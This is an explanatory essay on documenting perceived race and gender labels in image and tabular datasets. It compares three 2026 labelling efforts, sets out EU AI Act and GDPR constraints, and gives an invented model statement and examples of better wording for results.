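A vague label such as "non-white" can hide differences between datasets. Mickel trained several simple programs on COMPAS records from Florida to predict who would reoffend. None used race as an input, but each was trained on a different racial mix of people. Four of the training sets could all be labelled "white and non-white", although the non-white people were all Black in one and all Hispanic in another. Overall accuracy was about 68% for all four, but among Black defendants who did not reoffend, the share wrongly predicted to reoffend ranged from 34.8% to 41.0%. The training sets also differed in size, so the mix of people may not explain the whole range.

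Mickel also filled in the sheet for the COMPAS data, using what others had published about it. Many answers are "unclear" or "no motivation is provided". A sheet written years later can show what information is missing, but only the original makers of the dataset could have supplied that information.

Mickel checked the framework by discussing it with academics in Black studies, Latinx studies and sociology. That is a good test of the questions, but it doesn't show whether a developer with a deadline would answer them. CIRCSheets also doesn't cover gender, so dataset makers would have to adapt it for gender labels.

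Documenting these labels involves telling readers something about the annotators. Scheuerman and colleagues consider annotators' demographics as useful to know as those of the people pictured, but they oppose forcing anyone to disclose a marginalised identity. Reporting totals for the whole pool of annotators would mostly avoid that problem.

### Whether anyone completes or reads them

In 2024 Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou analysed 7,433 "dataset cards", the descriptions that accompany datasets on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, or popular datasets may get more attention from their makers. The section on considerations for using the data, where a warning about race labels would belong, had the smallest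 share of the text.

People read these documents when they have them at hand. In a 2021 study, Karen Boyd gave 23 participants a machine learning task with a deliberately problematic dataset, and gave 11 of them a datasheet. Those 11 opened it and raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. But they knew a researcher was listening to them think aloud, which may have made them more careful than they would be at work.

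The datasheet's questions can be hard to answer. When Amy Heger and colleagues (2022) asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to answer some of them, many had trouble seeing how the questions related to responsible AI.

Warnings and withdrawals don't always reach users either. Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan reported in 2021 that researchers had kept using MS-Celeb-1M and datasets derived from it after Microsoft took it down.

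The evidence is thin, but it favours short statements stored with the data. Users may never open a PDF of the documentation, but they will see the column names. A column name like "Race_perceived_by_US_annotators" is clumsy but much harder to misread than "race".

### Three recent sets of labels

Three recent papers added race and gender labels to existing images of people who had not labelled themselves. Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in the LAION-400M web images. In *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026) labelled two datasets used to train software that estimates where someone is looking. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled part of WIDER FACE, a standard test for face detectors.

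| | LAION-400M | Gaze datasets | WIDER-FAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what assigned the labels | A classifier trained on answers that models mostly agreed on | The FairFace model, then a human reviewer | One person |
| Race or ethnicity categories | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Doubtful cases | Labelled "unclear" | Labelled "Unsure" and left out of the ethnicity analysis | Whole picture removed |
| Agreement between people | Reported for 648 images | Not reported | Not measured |
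| Described as perceived | Yes | No | Yes |
| Access to the labels | On request, with conditions | Public | Public |

Girrbach and colleagues disclose the most about their labels. They explain that their seven categories come from earlier datasets and mix race with geography and ethnicity. They let the classifier leave people unlabelled, so more than half of the detected people have no race label. They prohibit using the labels for surveillance, predictive policing, biometric identification or commercial profiling, and share the labels only with researchers who accept these terms.

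However, the team also wrote a caption for each person that anyone can download. One published example describes "a woman with dark, curly hair", and another mentions "traditional Middle Eastern attire". A user could recover many of the restricted gender labels by searching the captions for "woman" and "man". Neutral captions, or the same access conditions for both files, would have prevented this.

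The main text also doesn't describe the two people who checked the labels, and the discussion of limitations doesn't mention any way for people in the pictures to have a label deleted. LAION-400M consists of links to pictures, and about 9% of the pictures were no longer available by September 2022, but a picture's row of labels remains after the picture disappears from the web.

Akgül and colleagues disclose much less. They used the FairFace model to predict each person's ethnicity and gender, and a human annotator corrected apparent mistakes. FairFace has seven races, but the gaze labels have only three: "Caucasian", "Asian" and "Afro-American". They don't explain how they handled FairFace's Latino, Middle Eastern and Indian categories, or report how often the annotator overruled the model. Readers would judge the labels very differently if the correction rate were 30% rather than 2%, though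 even a low rate could mean that the annotator tended to accept the model's predictions. An annotator could have checked for this with little effort by labelling 200 people without seeing the predictions.

The "Unsure" label applied only to ethnicity, so everyone had to be labeled male or female. "Unsure" covers 1% of the video frames in one dataset and 8% in the other. Frame counts don't show how many people were labeled. The smaller dataset, for example, has 12,950 "Afro-American" frames from an unstated number of people. If there were few, one person with unusual glasses could affect the whole group's result.

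These omissions matter because the reported gaps are large. On one dataset, the gaze program CrossGaze was wrong by an average of 16.8 degrees for people labelled Caucasian and 21.2 degrees for those labelled Afro-American. If poor lighting affects both the FairFace model and CrossGaze, the true gap could be larger or smaller.

Moussi and colleagues are open about their main weakness, stating repeatedly that one person assigned every label, that the labels describe perceived attributes, and that users should be cautious. They say they recorded ethnicity instead of skin colour because lighting makes skin colour hard to judge in these pictures (Barack Obama's skin tone visibly differs between two of them) and because European law refers to ethnic origin.

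They don't describe the annotator's background or say how consistent the labels were. As a check, they trained a simple classifier on the clearest faces and found that it reproduced most of the labels. An annotator who always labelled Filipinos "Indian" could pass that test, because the classifier would learn the same mistake. The annotator could instead have labelled 500 faces again a month later, and a second person could have labelled the same 500.

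They also removed a whole picture if the annotator marked even one face "Other" or "Undetermined", and don't report how many pictures they removed. If the annotator were unsure about 5% of faces, this rule would remove 5% of pictures with one face but 40% of pictures with ten. It would also remove everyone pictured with a person who didn't fit the four categories. The size of the groups is uncertain too, because it's unclear whether the table of groups counts pictures or faces. The table adds up to 16,256, exactly the number of images, although many pictures in WIDER FACE show several people.

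The word "perceived" is useful because it makes clear that the people pictured did not supply the labels, but it does not specify who or what did. In LAION-400M it refers to the output of a classifier, and in WIDER-FAIR to one person's opinion. Even careful dataset makers can drop the word when they describe their results. Moussi and colleagues, for example, report lower performance "for faces of Black individuals" in their abstract. A fuller phrase would be "perceived as Black by one annotator choosing from four categories".

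### Whether to label at all

A team should first decide whether it needs the labels. To estimate what share of a million photographs show people who look like women, it could label a random sample of 2,000, publish a figure accurate to about two percentage points, and delete the labels. Comparing a program's results across groups requires a label for each person, but only in the test set.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data, such as facial features, to infer a person's race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender is not on that list, but the Act treats systems that infer other protected characteristics from biometric data as high-risk, which probably includes gender classifiers. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU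 AI Act Update* (2026).

The ban on inferring race has an exception for labelling "lawfully acquired" biometric datasets, but scraped faces may not qualify. Several European authorities have fined Clearview AI for collecting faces from the web, and the Act separately bans AI systems that build face recognition databases by untargeted scraping.

University researchers may fall outside the EU AI Act because it exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). But that work must still comply with other EU law, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts the use of data revealing racial or ethnic origin. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's highest court held that this restriction applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A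 lab therefore probably can't avoid the restriction by calling its race labels guesses.

The AI Act allows some use of sensitive data to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendment, in force since 27 July, extended this permission through a new Article 4a. The European Commission first proposed a looser test. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies asked in January for such use to remain limited to what is strictly necessary, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the final agreement restored that standard. The digital rights network EDRi still argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards.

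According to the law firm DLA Piper, one condition for makers of high-risk systems is that no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job effectively. The Act's original rule also barred them from passing the data to anyone else and required them to delete it once they had corrected the bias. A lab that wants to publish race labels for others to download could hardly meet conditions like these. It would need a different legal basis, such as consent or the GDPR's provisions for research. The GDPR may change too, but *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) described those changes as still only proposed in mid-November.

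### A model statement

The statement below is for an invented dataset of 10,000 scraped faces, made to find out whether face detectors miss some groups more often than others. The statement assumes the dataset's makers have already settled the legal questions, because documentation can't make an unlawful dataset lawful.

The labels record the race and the gender presentation that annotators in the United States perceived from a photograph. They do not record identity, sex, ancestry, nationality or skin colour. None of the people pictured supplied or confirmed their labels.

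*Categories and their origin.* Five of the race categories come from the US government's 2024 standard. The team merged the standard's other two, American Indian or Alaska Native and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, into "another group", because annotators hardly ever chose them in a trial of 1,000 faces. The team wrote the gender options itself. Annotators could choose "can't tell" for either label.

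Three annotators from a pool of 60 adults in Los Angeles and Atlanta judged each face in April 2026. Each annotator labelled 500 faces and was paid $20 an hour. Of the 60, 24 described themselves as white, 14 as Black, 10 as Latino, 8 as Asian and 4 as Middle Eastern; 33 described themselves as women, 25 as men and 2 as non-binary. They saw the face, hair and neck, but no caption, model's suggestion or anyone else's answer. They answered the question "Which group would you say this person belongs to?" and could choose only one group. Staff had marked the faces by hand because a detector would have missed some.

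*Agreement.* The last column shows how often a second annotator chose the same category, given that one annotator had chosen it.

| Perceived race | Faces with at least two votes | Second annotator agreed |
|---|---|---|
| White | 4,200 | 90% |
| Black | 1,900 | 92% |
| Asian | 1,750 | 90% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 850 | 54% |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 550 | 50% |
| Another group | 60 | 24% |
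| Can't tell | 290 | 47% |
| No two annotators agreed | 400 | – |

| Perceived gender presentation | Faces with at least two votes | Second annotator agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly masculine | 5,150 | 97% |
| Mostly feminine | 4,500 | 97% |
| Mixed or neither | 80 | 32% |
| Can't tell | 210 | 53% |
| No two annotators agreed | 60 | – |

Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.76 for race and 0.91 for gender presentation. These are averages, and agreement on several categories is weak. The dataset contains all three votes for every face, including faces on which nobody agreed.

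*People the scheme cannot represent.* Annotators could not record that someone looked multiracial. A Black Latino person may appear under either "Black" or "Latino". "Asian" combines people from Korea, the Philippines and India, so a good result for the category may hide a poor result for one of these groups. The labels can't identify non-binary or transgender people, and "mixed or neither" is not a substitute. Annotators in another country might have used the same words differently.

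*Uses.* Researchers can use the labels to compare how often face detectors miss people in the larger perceived groups, and to study disagreement between annotators. "Another group" and "mixed or neither" are too small for comparisons. Users may not train or test programs that assign race or gender, use the pictures for face recognition, make decisions about anyone pictured, or present the labels as people's identities. The team gives the pictures and labels only to researchers who sign these terms, and will delete the labels at the end of 2029 unless a review finds they are still needed.

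*Correction and removal.* Anyone pictured can have their picture and labels removed without giving a reason. They need to send only the address of the page where the photograph appeared, not an identity document or a new picture. The team will act within 30 days, issue a new numbered version of the dataset and tell registered users to delete the old one. The team won't change annotators' votes, but anyone who prefers to stay in the dataset can add their own description in a separate column. Every month the team checks whether the original photographs are still online and removes from the dataset any that are not. The team can't undo studies that have already used a picture.

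A woman whose friend posted a holiday photo of her may never hear of this dataset, so she is unlikely to use the removal service. The monthly check would still protect her if her friend took the photo down.

### One result, written two ways

Suppose a researcher tests a face detector on this dataset. A weak sentence about the result would be:

> The detector is twice as likely to miss Latinos as white people.

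It presents the annotators' impressions as the identities of the people pictured, and it gives no numbers. It also seems to apply to all Latinos, although the test used photographs that somebody had put on the web. An improved version would be:

> The detector missed 6.0% of the 850 faces that at least two of three US annotators perceived as Hispanic or Latino, and 3.0% of the 4,200 faces that at least two perceived as White. The gap is 3.0 percentage points (95% interval: 1.3 to 4.7).

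Because the dataset keeps every vote, the researcher can also report that the detector missed 4.0% of the 350 faces that all three annotators saw as Latino, but 7.4% of the 500 on which one annotator disagreed.

An abstract has no room for all of this, but it can use an accurate sentence such as "The detector missed more faces that US annotators perceived as Latino than faces they perceived as white," which is only a few words longer than the weak version.
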